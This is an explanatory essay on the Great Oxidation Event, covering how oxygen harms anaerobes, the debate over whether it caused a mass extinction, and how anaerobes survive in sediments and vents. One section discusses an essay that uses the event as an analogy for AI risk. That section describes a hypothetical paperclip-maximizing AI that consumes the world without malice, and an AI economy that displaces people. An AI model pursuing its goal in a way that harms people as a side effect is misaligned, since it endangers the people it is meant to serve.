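# Refuges and the survival of displaced life after planetary transformations

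## How oxygen remade the Earth and displaced its first inhabitants

The Great Oxidation Event (GOE) was the first lasting build-up of free oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. It began about 2.4 billion years ago, when life was already more than a billion years old and consisted entirely of microbes. Most were anaerobes, which live without oxygen, and many were obligate anaerobes, which cannot grow in its presence. Other microbes, the cyanobacteria, produced the oxygen as waste. As it accumulated, organisms that had lived in the air and surface waters since the beginning could no longer survive there unless they evolved a tolerance for it. Some did, while others survived in places that oxygen did not reach, where their descendants still live, and an unknown number died out. In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the episode is also used as an analogy for a newcomer that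 changes a whole planet as a side effect of its own success.

### What anaerobes live on

Every cell lives by moving electrons from one substance (the donor) to another (the acceptor) and capturing part of the energy released. Oxygen yields the most energy of any acceptor in general use. The American Society for Microbiology's *Flexible Microbial Respiration* ranks the others, from highest energy yield to lowest, as nitrate, manganese oxides, iron(III), sulfate and carbon dioxide.

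The earliest microbes' main source of energy was probably methanogenesis, according to *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere*. In this process, a microbe combines hydrogen with carbon dioxide and releases methane. Other microbes fermented organic matter, and a few lived on sulfur and nitrogen compounds. Energy was limited because the hydrogen came from volcanoes and much of it escaped to space.

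Photosynthesis raised the budget. Light supplies the energy, but the cell still needs a donor of electrons to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter. The older kind, anoxygenic photosynthesis, draws them from hydrogen, hydrogen sulfide or dissolved iron, all of which run short. Cyanobacteria evolved a protein complex, photosystem II, that pulls electrons out of water instead. In outline,

$$CO_2 + H_2O \rightarrow CH_2O + O_2,$$

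where $CH_2O$ stands for organic matter. One estimate, which *A physiological perspective on the origin and evolution of photosynthesis* reports, is that anoxygenic photosynthesis multiplied the planet's yearly production of organic matter by about 2,000, and that the switch to water multiplied it again by about 30. The oxygen was simply what remained of the water.

The first cell to produce oxygen had the enzymes of an anaerobe, yet it did not poison itself. *The Barrier Properties of Biological Membranes Dictate How Cells Experience Oxidative Stress* calculates that oxygen escapes through the cell membrane so quickly that the concentration inside would have stayed near 25 nanomolar, roughly a ten-thousandth of that in water in contact with today's air. Even the most sensitive enzymes work at that level. Oxygen became dangerous much later, once it had built up in the environment.

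### Why the oxygen took so long to build up

Cyanobacteria probably arose between 3.2 and 2.8 billion years ago, according to *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity*, though other estimates exist. The air stayed almost free of oxygen for several hundred million years afterwards, partly because decaying organic matter uses up about as much oxygen as its production released. Oxygen is left over only when sediments bury organic carbon before it can decay, or bury certain iron and sulfur minerals. On the early Earth, this surplus met large sinks, as geochemists call substances that react with oxygen: dissolved iron and sulfide in the sea, methane in the air, and hydrogen and other gases from volcanoes.

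*Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (Kasting and Ji, 2025) estimates that burial now yields about 15.8 trillion moles of oxygen a year and that sinks remove about 17.7 trillion, which agree within their margins of error. Volcanic gases take up only about 2.2 trillion moles of the oxygen removed. Most of the rest goes into weathering old organic carbon and pyrite (iron sulfide) on land, which can happen only if the air already contains oxygen.

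Kasting and Ji describe "oxygen oases", microbial mats and stretches of surface ocean where oxygen collected while the atmosphere contained almost none. Dissolved oxygen there may have reached 8% of the modern value, or a few percent at most in more detailed models. Oxygen that escaped drifted off in plumes and lasted perhaps four hours. For a long time, then, oxygen was confined to enclaves and anaerobes lived everywhere else, the reverse of the present distribution.

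Why the balance tipped when it did is still open. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, run through the candidates. Hydrogen escaping to space may have left the planet steadily more oxidized, volcanic gases may have become less reactive, hot vents may have delivered less iron to the sea, and phosphorus, which limits all photosynthesis, may have become less scarce. Their own model treats the event as a contest. Anoxygenic photosynthesizers need iron and phosphate, while cyanobacteria need phosphate but no iron. Let $f_1$ be the supply of iron, $f_2$ the supply of phosphate and $c$ the rate at which cyanobacteria reproduce. The anaerobic world is stable against them as long as

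$$f_1 - f_2 > \frac{(c+1)(c-1)}{c}.$$

If iron declines far enough, it runs out before the phosphate does. Cyanobacteria grow on the remaining phosphate, and their oxygen rusts the iron that still arrives, depriving the competitors that use iron as an electron donor.

How easily such a change can be reversed depends on how fast the other sinks remove oxygen, a rate written $b$. Olejarz and colleagues consider a case with $f_2 = 80$ and $c = 10$, where the threshold for iron is 89.9 (the units are arbitrary). With fast removal, $b = 100$, the two kinds of microbe coexist while the iron supply falls from 89.9 to about 82.6, and restoring the iron would reverse the change. With slower removal, $b = 80$, a world dominated by cyanobacteria is already stable at any iron supply below about 98.8. The switch at 89.9 is then abrupt, and iron would have to rise above 98.8 to reverse it. The model shows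 how a slow geological change could cause a sudden shift that is hard to reverse, but it doesn't date the GOE or prove that it happened this way.

Another feedback may have operated in the atmosphere. In the model of *Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (2026), sunlight splits hydrogen peroxide near the ground into fragments that speed up the reaction of methane with oxygen. Ozone, which forms from oxygen, blocks the light that splits the peroxide. More oxygen therefore produces more ozone, which reduces the amount of oxygen that methane destroys, so oxygen keeps rising until some other process stops it.

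### Dates and levels

Geochemists give past amounts of oxygen as fractions of the present atmospheric level (PAL), which is 21% of the air. The best evidence for the early values comes from sulfur isotopes, the lighter and heavier versions of the atom. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light acting on volcanic sulfur dioxide forms products with unusual proportions of these isotopes, and the different products carry those proportions into the sediment. With even a trace of oxygen, nearly all the sulfur turns into sulfate, which mixes the products and erases the pattern. Kasting and Ji show that the pattern is strong in rocks from 2.7 to 2.5 billion years ago and almost absent after about 2.3 billion years ago. This is usually taken to mean that oxygen was below one hundred-thousandth of PAL before the GOE, and several recent papers put the limit at a millionth. Changes in other rocks support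 this, as grains of pyrite and uraninite, which oxygen destroys, disappear from river sandstones and rust-colored "red beds" appear on land.

*Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* notes that claims of short-lived "whiffs" of oxygen before the lasting rise have been challenged because the samples may have oxidized long after they formed. *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode* dates the start of the lasting rise to about 2.43 billion years ago and links later fluctuations to a series of ice ages, with oxygen peaking between them. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* describes an overshoot to between 1 and 40% of the present atmospheric level, followed by a collapse before 2.06 billion years ago.

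Estimates of oxygen levels after that range from one ten-thousandth to one-tenth of the present atmospheric level (PAL). Kasting and Ji argue for a tenth, because much below it volcanic gases would have consumed more oxygen than the weathering of organic carbon did, and the atmosphere might have lost its oxygen again. The sulfur pattern never returned, so presumably this did not happen. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on one model of how rocks weather, and some chemical indicators still suggest lower levels. Even at a tenth of PAL, the air would have been only about 2% oxygen, and much of the ocean's interior had none.

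### How oxygen stops an anaerobe

Oxygen is poisonous even though it barely reacts with most of what makes up a cell. *The molecular mechanisms and physiological consequences of oxidative stress* (Imlay, 2013) attributes this low reactivity to the molecule's two unpaired electrons, which are arranged so that it can accept new ones only one at a time, and to its weak pull on the first. Proteins, fats, sugars and DNA do not give up single electrons easily, but certain metal atoms and helper molecules inside enzymes do, and anaerobic metabolism depends on them heavily. Cells also cannot keep oxygen out, because it crosses membranes about as fast as it moves through water.

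Oxygen does its most direct damage to enzymes that use a radical, an atom with an unpaired electron. *Rational engineering of facultative anaerobiosis enables commensal survival in the oxygenated gut* (Rose, Langford-Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes how oxygen stops anaerobes from processing pyruvate, which cells make by breaking down sugar. Anaerobes have two main enzymes for processing it. One, pyruvate formate lyase, carries a radical on one link of its protein chain. Oxygen bonds to the radical and the chain breaks there, beyond repair. The other enzyme uses iron-sulfur clusters, small cages of iron and sulfur atoms that readily release electrons. Oxygen takes the electrons and the clusters disintegrate. With both enzymes disabled, pyruvate accumulates and the cell loses both energy and raw material.

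Slower damage comes from reactive oxygen species, which form when oxygen picks up stray electrons. One electron makes superoxide, two make hydrogen peroxide and three make the hydroxyl radical, all much stronger oxidants than oxygen itself. They form whenever oxygen collides with a part of a working enzyme that can pass it electrons. In *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that grows with or without oxygen, Imlay estimates that peroxide forms at 10 to 15 micromolar per second. Superoxide and peroxide attack enzymes with exposed iron. The iron atoms oxidize and drop out, and the enzymes and the cell's growth stop, as *The Fumarate Reductase of Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron, unlike That of Escherichia coli* summarizes.

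Cells have defenses against this second kind of damage. Superoxide dismutase converts superoxide into peroxide and oxygen, and catalases and peroxidases break down the peroxide. In *E. coli*, these enzymes keep superoxide below one molecule per cell. By Imlay's figures, even that is barely enough, because the remaining peroxide can disable half of a vulnerable enzyme in as little as 20 minutes. Repair takes about five minutes, so even in a healthy bacterium that is well adapted to air, a sizable minority of the enzyme is inactive at any moment.

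Obligate anaerobes have most of the defenses against oxygen's toxic by-products, so Lu and Imlay (2021), in *When anaerobes encounter oxygen*, reject the long-popular explanation that these organisms never evolved them. Some have a variant better suited to their situation. According to *Stimulation of Surface Polysaccharide Production under Aerobic Conditions Confers Aerotolerance*, their superoxide reductase removes superoxide without producing oxygen, unlike superoxide dismutase. Anaerobes remain vulnerable because oxygen directly attacks the radicals and exposed metal centers in their enzymes, which scavenging its by-products cannot prevent.

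Microbes that moved into oxygen mostly discarded the parts that were vulnerable to it. *Cellular defenses against superoxide and hydrogen peroxide* describes them losing radical enzymes and exposed clusters, and adding defenses, while oxygen was still rising very slowly. Khademian and Imlay (2020) point out in *How Microbes Evolved to Tolerate Oxygen* that this meant losing efficiency, because the discarded chemistry makes anaerobic life efficient.

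Rose and colleagues have in effect rerun part of this adaptation in the laboratory. They took *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*, an obligate anaerobe of the human gut that stops growing at 0.5% oxygen, and repaired its weak points one after another:

- Replacing an iron-sulfur electron carrier with an iron-free one helped the bacterium compete at 0.5 and 1% oxygen, but it still could not grow at 2%.
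- Adding the oxygen-tolerant enzyme that *E. coli* uses for pyruvate allowed growth at 2%.
- Deleting a gene whose product generates peroxide helped at 3%.
- A hydrogen-using enzyme from *E. coli* improved growth at 5%, provided that hydrogen was available.
- Replacing an enzyme needed to make arginine and the building blocks of DNA brought robust growth at 10%, about half the modern level.

Each repair revealed another fault. No single trait would therefore have been enough for an anaerobe to adapt to rising oxygen, and a lineage that solved one problem might have benefited very little. Three of the five repairs also used enzymes from a species that had already adapted, a source that the first microbes exposed to oxygen did not have.

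The experiment also shows why the dispute over ancient oxygen levels matters. Rose and colleagues put the unmodified bacterium's tolerance at about 0.02% oxygen, a thousandth of PAL. If the air after the GOE held a tenth of PAL, it exceeded that limit a hundredfold. At the lowest estimate, one ten-thousandth of PAL, the same bacterium could have lived in the open. A modern gut microbe is an imperfect stand-in for an ancient one, but how much territory the anaerobes lost clearly depends on how much oxygen the air held, which is still unsettled.

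### Refuges and displaced life

A refuge, or refugium (plural refugia), is a place where a population persists after conditions elsewhere have become unlivable for it. An anaerobe's refuge must lose oxygen faster than it arrives and supply something to live on. Sea-floor mud and animal guts can meet both conditions. *Energy Conservation in Fermentations of Anaerobic Bacteria* reports that one group of fermenting bacteria, whose key enzyme carries a permanently exposed radical, is known only from guts and strictly anaerobic marine sediments. The group's chemistry still works as well as it did before, but in a much smaller part of the world.

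Bacteria like these are displaced life, meaning organisms or people that lost most of their former range or standing to a new regime but did not die out. The term covers lineages (lines of descent) that survive through one branch after nearly all the others have gone, as well as lineages that survive in enormous numbers.

### The oxygen analogy in the AI debate

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published "Precedents for the Unprecedented", an essay that pairs fears about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with similar events in history and nature. Miller lists the Great Oxidation Event, along with leaded gasoline and space debris, as an externality, a cost that falls on bystanders. According to Miller, cyanobacteria became enormously more capable, and their waste poisoned almost everything then alive and caused a mass extinction of anaerobic life. He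 calls this a precedent for the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips consumes the world for materials without any ill will toward its inhabitants.

The comparison works well as a case of harm without malice. Cyanobacteria benefited from using water as a source of electrons, and they would have prospered just as much if the leftover oxygen had been harmless. The extinction is less certain, because researchers disagree about how many lineages died. Miller also does not discuss the survivors, which complicate the precedent. The event is supposed to show how a planet's inhabitants can perish as a side effect, but some of their lineages have survived under the new conditions for 2.4 billion years. They did have the advantage of time. Hundreds of millions of years passed between the first cyanobacteria and the change in the air, and nobody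 expects a transition driven by AI to be so slow.

Still, the anaerobes' survival raises two questions that the extinction story leaves out. Suppose an AI economy, one in which AI systems and machines do nearly all the work, including building more machines, changed the Earth as thoroughly as oxygen did. Could people find places in it to go on living, as the anaerobes did? And if some could, would that be enough?

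## Whether the rise of oxygen was a mass extinction

James Miller gives the familiar version of the GOE, in which oxygen wiped out almost everything then alive. The biologist Lynn Margulis and the writer Dorion Sagan named this the "oxygen holocaust" in their 1986 book *Microcosmos*. The biochemist Christian de Duve (2005), in *Oxygen*, calls it a hypothesis that Margulis publicized, and supports it by noting that oxygen's by-products kill today's strict anaerobes. This toxicity explains how oxygen could have caused an extinction, but it doesn't establish that one happened.

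Other writers treat the hypothesis as settled. Grist's *When a species poisons an entire planet* describes a "vast" mass extinction that drove anaerobes into places with little oxygen. West (2022), in *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, ranks the extinction among the most disastrous biological events in Earth's history, but gives no evidence that it happened.

West also puts the oxygen pressure during the GOE at 150 to 200 millimeters of mercury, which is roughly today's level or higher. Kasting and Ji favor a tenth of PAL for the period afterwards, or about 16 millimeters, and many geochemists argue for less. High figures have some precedent. Carbonate rocks from about 2.3 to 2.0 billion years ago contain unusually heavy carbon. In standard models, this implies that photosynthesis released 12 to 22 times as much oxygen as the air now holds, but geochemists have since found other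 explanations for the heavy carbon. West's high figure therefore makes the anaerobes' loss of territory look larger than it probably was.

### Why the rocks cannot settle it

Paleontologists recognize a mass extinction by identifying the shells, bones and leaves in successive layers of rock and finding a level at which many kinds disappear. The usual lists of mass extinctions cover only the last 540 million years, when such remains were plentiful. Most microbes are tiny spheres or rods that look much alike even when alive, and very few have left fossils that anyone can identify.

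The fossil record is poor even for cyanobacteria, the microbes that caused the GOE. The oldest fossils that paleontologists accept as cyanobacteria are about 1.9 billion years old and formed some 500 million years after these organisms changed the atmosphere. Supposed cyanobacteria from 3.5 billion years ago turned out to be mineral structures from hot vents, and chemical traces in rocks 2.7 billion years old turned out to be contamination. The rocks are therefore unlikely to contain a usable record of which organisms the GOE killed.

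Ancient DNA does not help either. The oldest DNA sequenced by early 2022 was about 1.2 million years old, according to *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* (Hahn, Farag and colleagues, 2022). Researchers have since recovered DNA about 2 million years old from Greenland, but the rise of oxygen happened more than a thousand times as long ago.

Biologists therefore reconstruct early life from the genomes of organisms alive today, which leaves out lineages with no living descendants. The result is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its survivors. *Dating phototrophic microbial lineages with reticulate gene histories* (Magnabosco, Moore and colleagues, 2018) estimates when cyanobacteria diverged. In one of its models, the line leading to cyanobacteria split from its nearest non-photosynthetic relatives about 2.83 billion years ago, and the last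 common ancestor of all living cyanobacteria lived about 2.31 billion years ago. Any side branch that formed in the 520 million years between has no living member in the data. The dates don't show how many such branches there were, or whether they died out during the GOE or at another time.

Chemical evidence tracks the amount of life better than its diversity. From isotopes in sulfate minerals, some geochemists infer that the biosphere shrank by more than 80%, but they place the collapse at the end of the GOE and link it to a change in nutrient supply, not to poisoning. A population can also lose 80% of its members without losing any lineages. According to Grist, oxygen destroyed the methane that had kept the planet warm, and the resulting ice ages reduced nearly all life, including cyanobacteria. Even proof of a wave of extinctions would therefore not show that oxygen had killed organisms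 directly.

### When microbes began to use oxygen

Some researchers have approached the question through the enzymes of surviving lineages. Aerobes, organisms that use oxygen, would have benefited from the Great Oxidation Event (GOE). If they had already existed for hundreds of millions of years by then, life would have had more time to adapt and fewer lineages need have died out. If aerobes appeared only after the GOE, all life would have been unprepared for the change.

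The usual method is a molecular clock. Researchers compare versions of a gene or protein in living species and convert the differences into years, using fossils or events of known age. For this question, the most useful proteins are the oxygen reductases, enzymes that pass electrons to oxygen at the end of aerobic respiration.

Bacteria complicate molecular clock dating because they pass genes to distantly related species, a process called lateral gene transfer. If a gene arises in one group and later moves to a distant one, a clock analysis based on ordinary inheritance will place the gene in the last common ancestor of both groups, which may have lived a billion years before the gene arose.

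In *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, Trost and colleagues therefore assumed, based on the geology, that there was no usable oxygen before the Great Oxidation Event (GOE), and they allowed any amount of gene transfer. They searched 953 microbial genomes for oxygen reductases, then marked the groups that had them on a family tree that other researchers had already dated. The *bd* oxidases appeared in 41 separate groups, only one of which was older than the GOE. The heme-copper reductases, the other kind, appeared in 33 groups, nearly all of them younger than the GOE. The groups' ages cluster between about 1.8 and 1.6 billion years. They conclude that each kind of reductase arose around the time of the GOE and then spread by gene transfer. Their family trees of the enzymes imply more than 120 transfers for each kind.

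They also suggest that oxygen-producing photosynthesis began only shortly before the GOE. In a simple model they cite, the new oxygen overwhelms the planet's sinks within about 100,000 years. They acknowledge that this is a minority view, but this sequence of events would be the most likely to cause a mass extinction, because anaerobes would have had little time to adapt and no established aerobes to acquire genes from. Even so, Trost and colleagues propose that the rise stopped at about 2% oxygen, a tenth of PAL, because oxygen at that level disables the enzyme cyanobacteria use to take nitrogen from the air, and they cannot grow without nitrogen.

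Husain, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular clock evidence for an Archean diversification of heme-copper oxygen reductase enzymes*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. (The Archean eon ended 2.5 billion years ago.) They gathered 35,984 sequences of the heme-copper enzymes and their close relatives, selected a representative 386, and ran 72 molecular clocks under different assumptions. To limit the problem of gene transfer, they dated the enzymes' family tree rather than the species tree, and calibrated it with groups in which the enzyme appears to have passed from parent to offspring. They estimated that the reductases that bind oxygen weakly, and so tend to suit places where it is fairly plentiful, are about 3.2 billion years old (95% range roughly 3.5 to 2.9 billion). Leaving out two unusual sequences lowered the estimate to about 2.9 billion.

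Both results depend partly on their starting assumptions. Because Trost and colleagues rule out oxygen before the GOE, they have to explain any older group of carriers by later transfer. Husain and colleagues required the root of their tree to be at least 2.75 billion years old, which places the origin of the wider enzyme family before the GOE. They took that minimum from an earlier estimate of the age of living cyanobacteria, but with their own clocks they dated the cyanobacterial enzymes to only about 2.4 billion years ago. They also report that the dates they calculated without sequence data generally overlapped with the final ones. The sequences may have contributed less than the precise figures suggest.

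In 2026, a team led by Luo Haiwei at the Chinese University of Hong Kong tried an approach that does not depend on a few chosen oxygen genes. The researchers used a machine-learning program to identify which features of 80,000 bacterial genomes best separate aerobes from anaerobes. The program selected 40 genes, most of them for basic tasks such as producing energy and managing stress. Because the prediction uses many genes together, it still works when a genome is incomplete. The team applied the method to a dated tree of bacteria and estimated that the first aerobes appeared about 2.7 billion years ago, 200 to 400 million years before the GOE. They would have lived in oxygen oases between a few millimeters and a few meters across. However, the method infers the habits of ancient bacteria from patterns in modern ones, and the accuracy of its dates depends on the accuracy of the tree.

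Other work also supports an early start for oxygen use. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* cites dates of about 3.33 to 2.85 billion years ago for most oxygen-using protein families, and Trost and colleagues concede that nearly all clock studies put such enzymes before the GOE. Gene transfer can push many of these dates in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, models of the early ocean allow for oxygen oases, and some aerobes probably lived in them.

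If so, the GOE was less of a shock than the mass extinction account suggests. By the time oxygen built up in the air, some microbes would already have had working oxygen enzymes that others could acquire through gene transfer, much as Rose and colleagues' gut anaerobe received enzymes from *E. coli*. But this would not have helped every lineage, since most anaerobes lived far from any oxygen oasis.

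Late dates do not require a sudden crisis either. Trost and colleagues' results suggest that many groups acquired their reductases 600 to 800 million years after the GOE began. If so, their ancestors lived all that time without using these enzymes to respire oxygen. Some may have tolerated oxygen, and others must have had somewhere to avoid it.

### What a sulfur spring can show

At Zodletone Spring in southwestern Oklahoma, sulfide-saturated water rises from underground and keeps the sediment free of oxygen, even though sunlight reaches it. Hahn and colleagues used this sediment to represent the Earth's surface before the rise of oxygen, and the water above it, which is exposed to air, to represent the surface afterward.

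Hahn and colleagues sequenced DNA from samples of the sediment and the water and assembled it into genomes. The sediment yielded 516 genomes from 300 families, while the water yielded 114 genomes from 79 families, although the team had sequenced slightly more DNA from the water. About two-thirds of the sediment genomes belonged to families that were either new to science or rare, whereas well-known groups dominated the water. The team infers that oxygen curtailed many old lineages and that today's rare anaerobes may be remnants of groups that once thrived. They describe the GOE as the first and arguably the most profound extinction in the Earth's history.

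The difference between the two communities is large, but oxygen is not its only possible cause. The sediment is rich in sulfite, thiosulfate and other forms of sulfur, which support different specialists, and its conditions are unusually stable. Hahn and colleagues offer both as reasons for the sediment's diversity. Mud also differs from open water in ways unrelated to oxygen, and the study has no oxygenated sediment for comparison. The air over Oklahoma also contains at least ten times as much oxygen as the air did after the GOE, by most estimates.

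Here, "rare" groups are those with five or fewer genomes in one reference database. A family may have few genomes there because it is scarce in the world, or because few biologists have sampled the places where it lives.

A more basic limit is that all 300 families are still alive. Evidence from the spring can show, at most, that oxygen confined them to a smaller range. It cannot show how many other families oxygen eliminated, or even that these were common 2.5 billion years ago.

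The study is more useful for identifying which microbes might have died out, and how. Before the GOE, volcanic sulfur dioxide dissolved in shallow waters and may have kept them well supplied with sulfite, which some microbes use as an electron acceptor. Sulfite does not last in oxygenated water, and after the GOE sulfate replaced it as the main form of sulfur available to life. Microbes that depended on sulfite in surface waters could have lost their supply, whether or not oxygen poisoned them. If whole lineages disappeared, such microbes are plausible candidates.

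### The ocean that stayed anoxic

Most of the ocean gained oxygen much later than the air did. Geologists once thought that the deep sea gained oxygen about 1.85 billion years ago, when the iron deposits called banded iron formations stopped forming. Mentel and Martin (2010), in *Anaerobic animals from an ancient, anoxic ecological niche*, report newer isotope evidence that deep water was not fully oxygenated until about 580 million years ago, and some later estimates put the change within the last 500 million years. Until then, much of the sea below the sunlit layer (roughly the top 200 meters) remained without oxygen.

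Much of the anaerobes' old habitat therefore lasted for about 1.8 billion years after the GOE began. Microbes in deep water and in the mud beneath it did not need to escape into refuges, because oxygen did not reach them. Anaerobes may have lost a greater volume of habitat when the deep ocean later gained oxygen than during the GOE. The number of lineages that died out then is as uncertain as the number that died out during the GOE.

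Anaerobes that lived by photosynthesis could not take refuge in deep water because it is dark. They needed light as well as protection from oxygen, and the GOE removed most places that offered both. Some of these places probably remained. Mentel and Martin note that oxygen-free water may have extended into the lower part of the sunlit layer.

One group of photosynthetic anaerobes, the green sulfur bacteria, even seems to have expanded. Magnabosco and colleagues find that the living members of the group diversified less than 1.8 billion years ago, long after the GOE, and suggest that the bacteria had moved into a new niche. Oxygen may have helped create that niche. Oxygen in the air weathered pyrite on land, which released large amounts of sulfate. Other anaerobes in the sea turned sulfate into sulfide, which green sulfur bacteria can use in photosynthesis.

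Nitrogen offers a similar example. Anammox bacteria live by combining ammonium with nitrite, which they can do only where there is no oxygen. Yet according to *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations*, anammox seems to have evolved only after the atmosphere gained oxygen. Before then, the sea held plenty of ammonium but little oxidized nitrogen such as nitrite. Oxygen therefore gave some anaerobes new sources of energy in places it did not reach, even as it poisoned others.

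### Ways of living and lineages

Anaerobic ways of living clearly survived the rise of oxygen. Microbes still ferment, produce methane and respire sulfate, and chemical evidence shows that the last two are older than the GOE. This does not show that particular lineages survived, because one lineage may die out and another may take up its way of living, sometimes with the help of transferred genes.

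Complex cells are a disputed case. Mitochondria, the parts of these cells that usually consume oxygen, can work without it in some species from all six major groups of complex life. Mentel and Martin argue that these species inherited the ability from a common ancestor that lived when the seas were mostly anoxic. Other biologists think that some of them acquired the necessary genes later, from bacteria. If they are right, some of today's anaerobes descend from aerobes that moved into anoxic places after the GOE, and their presence there is not evidence that an older anaerobic lineage survived.

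A lineage also does not have to stay in one refuge. The L'Atalante basin, a brine pool on the floor of the Mediterranean, has lacked oxygen for only about 50,000 years, but it contains microbes from lineages more than a billion years old. Mentel and Martin attribute this to dispersal, with the microbes arriving from other anoxic places already able to live there. Such a lineage can outlast each of its refuges if it can reach a new one before the old one becomes uninhabitable.

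The Great Oxidation Event may still have caused a mass extinction. It certainly drove anaerobes from the open air and much of the surface ocean, and it may have ended thousands of lineages that lived nowhere else. But the claim that it killed most life is a guess based on the toxicity of oxygen, and the long persistence of anoxic water is evidence against the strongest versions of that claim.

Survivorship bias can also make the event look less deadly than it may have been. The anaerobes that live in mud, vents and guts today descend from lineages whose refuges lasted or that left them in time. Other refuges must have dried out, frozen or filled with oxygen, and any lineage confined to them died out without leaving a genome. The survivors are evidence that refuge was possible, but not of how likely a typical lineage was to find it.

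## Anaerobes in sediments and vents

Seawater carries oxygen to most of the sea floor, but in coastal mud the oxygen usually runs out within a few millimeters of the surface. Microbes in that top layer consume it faster than the water can replace it, so the mud below stays anoxic. This protects the anaerobes living there, which oxygen would harm, but only as long as the microbes above have food. Some anaerobes at hot vents and in deep rock depend less on the surface because they live on hydrogen, which forms when water reacts with rock.

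### How mud keeps oxygen out

In fine mud, the water between the grains hardly moves, so oxygen travels through it by diffusion, the drift of molecules from higher to lower concentration. The downward flow of oxygen through each square meter is $-\varphi D\,dc/dz$, where $\varphi$ is the porosity (the fraction of the mud's volume that is water), $D$ is the diffusivity of oxygen in the pores, and $c(z)$ is the oxygen concentration at depth $z$.

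Suppose that microbes consume oxygen at a constant rate $R$ per cubic meter of mud wherever any is present. Once the concentrations have settled, the oxygen that enters each thin layer must equal the oxygen that leaves it plus the oxygen that microbes consume there. This gives

$$\varphi D\,\frac{d^2c}{dz^2} = R.$$

At the surface, the concentration is that of the water above, $C$. At the depth $L$ where oxygen runs out, both the concentration and its slope are zero, because nothing passes any further. The solution is a parabola, $c(z) = C(1 - z/L)^2$, whose slope at the surface is $-2C/L$. The mud's total uptake of oxygen per square meter, $J$, is therefore $2\varphi DC/L$, and

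$$L = \frac{2\varphi D C}{J}.$$

With a porosity of 0.8, a diffusivity of $10^{-9}$ square meters per second and an oxygen concentration of 0.25 moles per cubic meter, oxygen reaches a depth of about 3.5 mm in mud that takes up 10 millimoles of oxygen per square meter per day. It reaches about 35 cm if the mud takes up only 0.1 millimoles.

Since microbes consume all the oxygen that enters, $J = RL$, and the formula becomes $L = \sqrt{2\varphi DC/R}$. Four times as much oxygen in the water would push the boundary only twice as deep, if each cubic meter of mud kept consuming oxygen at the same rate. As a rough estimate for the period after the GOE, if oxygen in the air was at a tenth of PAL and the mud consumed it as fast as it does now, oxygen would have reached only about a third of its present depth.

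### Measurements from the sea floor

These inputs are realistic for coastal mud. *Sediment oxygen consumption* (Jørgensen, Wenzhöfer and colleagues, 2022) describes mud from a polluted bay with a porosity of 0.79 and an oxygen uptake of 13 millimoles per square meter per day. Oxygen's diffusivity in open water at 10 °C is $1.46 \times 10^{-9}$ square meters per second. The paper's correction for the winding path around the grains lowers this to about $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ in the mud. The assumed oxygen concentration matches the average for the modern ocean.

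Deep-sea water is near 2 °C, and with a typical porosity of 0.75 the diffusivity of oxygen in the sediment falls to about $0.6 \times 10^{-9}$ m²/s. This reduces the estimated depth of oxygen penetration there from 35 cm to about 19 cm. The estimate also uses an unusually low oxygen uptake of 0.1 millimoles per square metre per day, compared with an average of about 0.6 for the abyssal sea floor.

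Jørgensen and colleagues also fitted a curve to uptakes and penetration depths measured around the world. The curve gives a depth of 3.9 mm for an uptake of 10 millimoles and 22 cm for 0.1 millimoles, and the simple formula agrees well with it at both uptakes. But individual sites scatter widely around the curve. At one station in the Atacama Trench off Chile, the formula with the deep-sea values predicts only about 1 cm, while instruments measured 3 cm.

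Part of the scatter arises because oxygen consumption varies with depth. In the Atacama core, it peaked in the top half centimeter, where fresh food lands, and again at the bottom of the oxygenated layer. Anaerobes cause the lower peak. Many of them respire sulfate and release hydrogen sulfide, which diffuses upward and reacts with oxygen, either directly or by way of iron minerals. Jørgensen and colleagues estimate that such reactions account for 25 to 50% of the oxygen consumed in continental shelf sediments. In one saltwater reservoir, they halved the depth that oxygen reached. The anaerobes' waste therefore helps to keep oxygen away from them, although the oxygen-using organisms above them consume at least half of the oxygen.

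In sediments near fish farms, how deep oxygen reaches depends closely on the food supply. *Biogeochemical impacts of fish farming on coastal sediments* reports that oxygen reached only 0.45 to 1.2 mm deep next to the cages, where waste feed and feces pile up, compared with 1.4 to 3.25 mm at sites 150 meters away.

### Where the barrier fails

Sand protects anaerobes from oxygen much less than mud does, because waves and currents push water through it and carry oxygen in much faster than diffusion could. *Oxygen dynamics in shelf seas sediments incorporating seasonal variability* reports measurements of oxygen reaching less than 1 mm into the sediment at three muddy sites and about 46 mm at a sandy one. Sand of this kind covers about half of the shallowest part of the continental shelf.

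Animals also carry oxygen into the mud. Lugworms and clams pump water through their burrows, creating oxygenated tunnels in otherwise oxygen-free sediment. In an experiment that Jørgensen and colleagues describe, researchers put dark, oxygen-free sediment from the German coast into a tank and added both animals. Within a week, much of the sediment had turned brown with rust. A natural population of 50 lugworms per square meter can completely mix the top 30 cm in a year. Burrowing animals appeared well over a billion years after the GOE, so anaerobes at the time of the GOE lived in mud that no animals disturbed.

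The barrier fails completely under the ocean gyres, large rotating current systems whose centers are poor in nutrients. Little grows in the water there, so little food sinks, and sediment builds up by only 0.1 to 1 mm per thousand years. At a site in the South Pacific Gyre, the measured oxygen uptake was 0.23 millimoles per square meter per day. The formula with the deep-sea values predicts that oxygen would reach a depth of about 8 cm at that rate, but it continues through tens of meters of sediment to the volcanic rock below. Nearly all the consumption takes place in the top few centimeters, and almost nothing deeper down reacts with the remaining oxygen. By one estimate, oxygen penetrates the whole sediment column across 9 to 37% of the world's sea floor.

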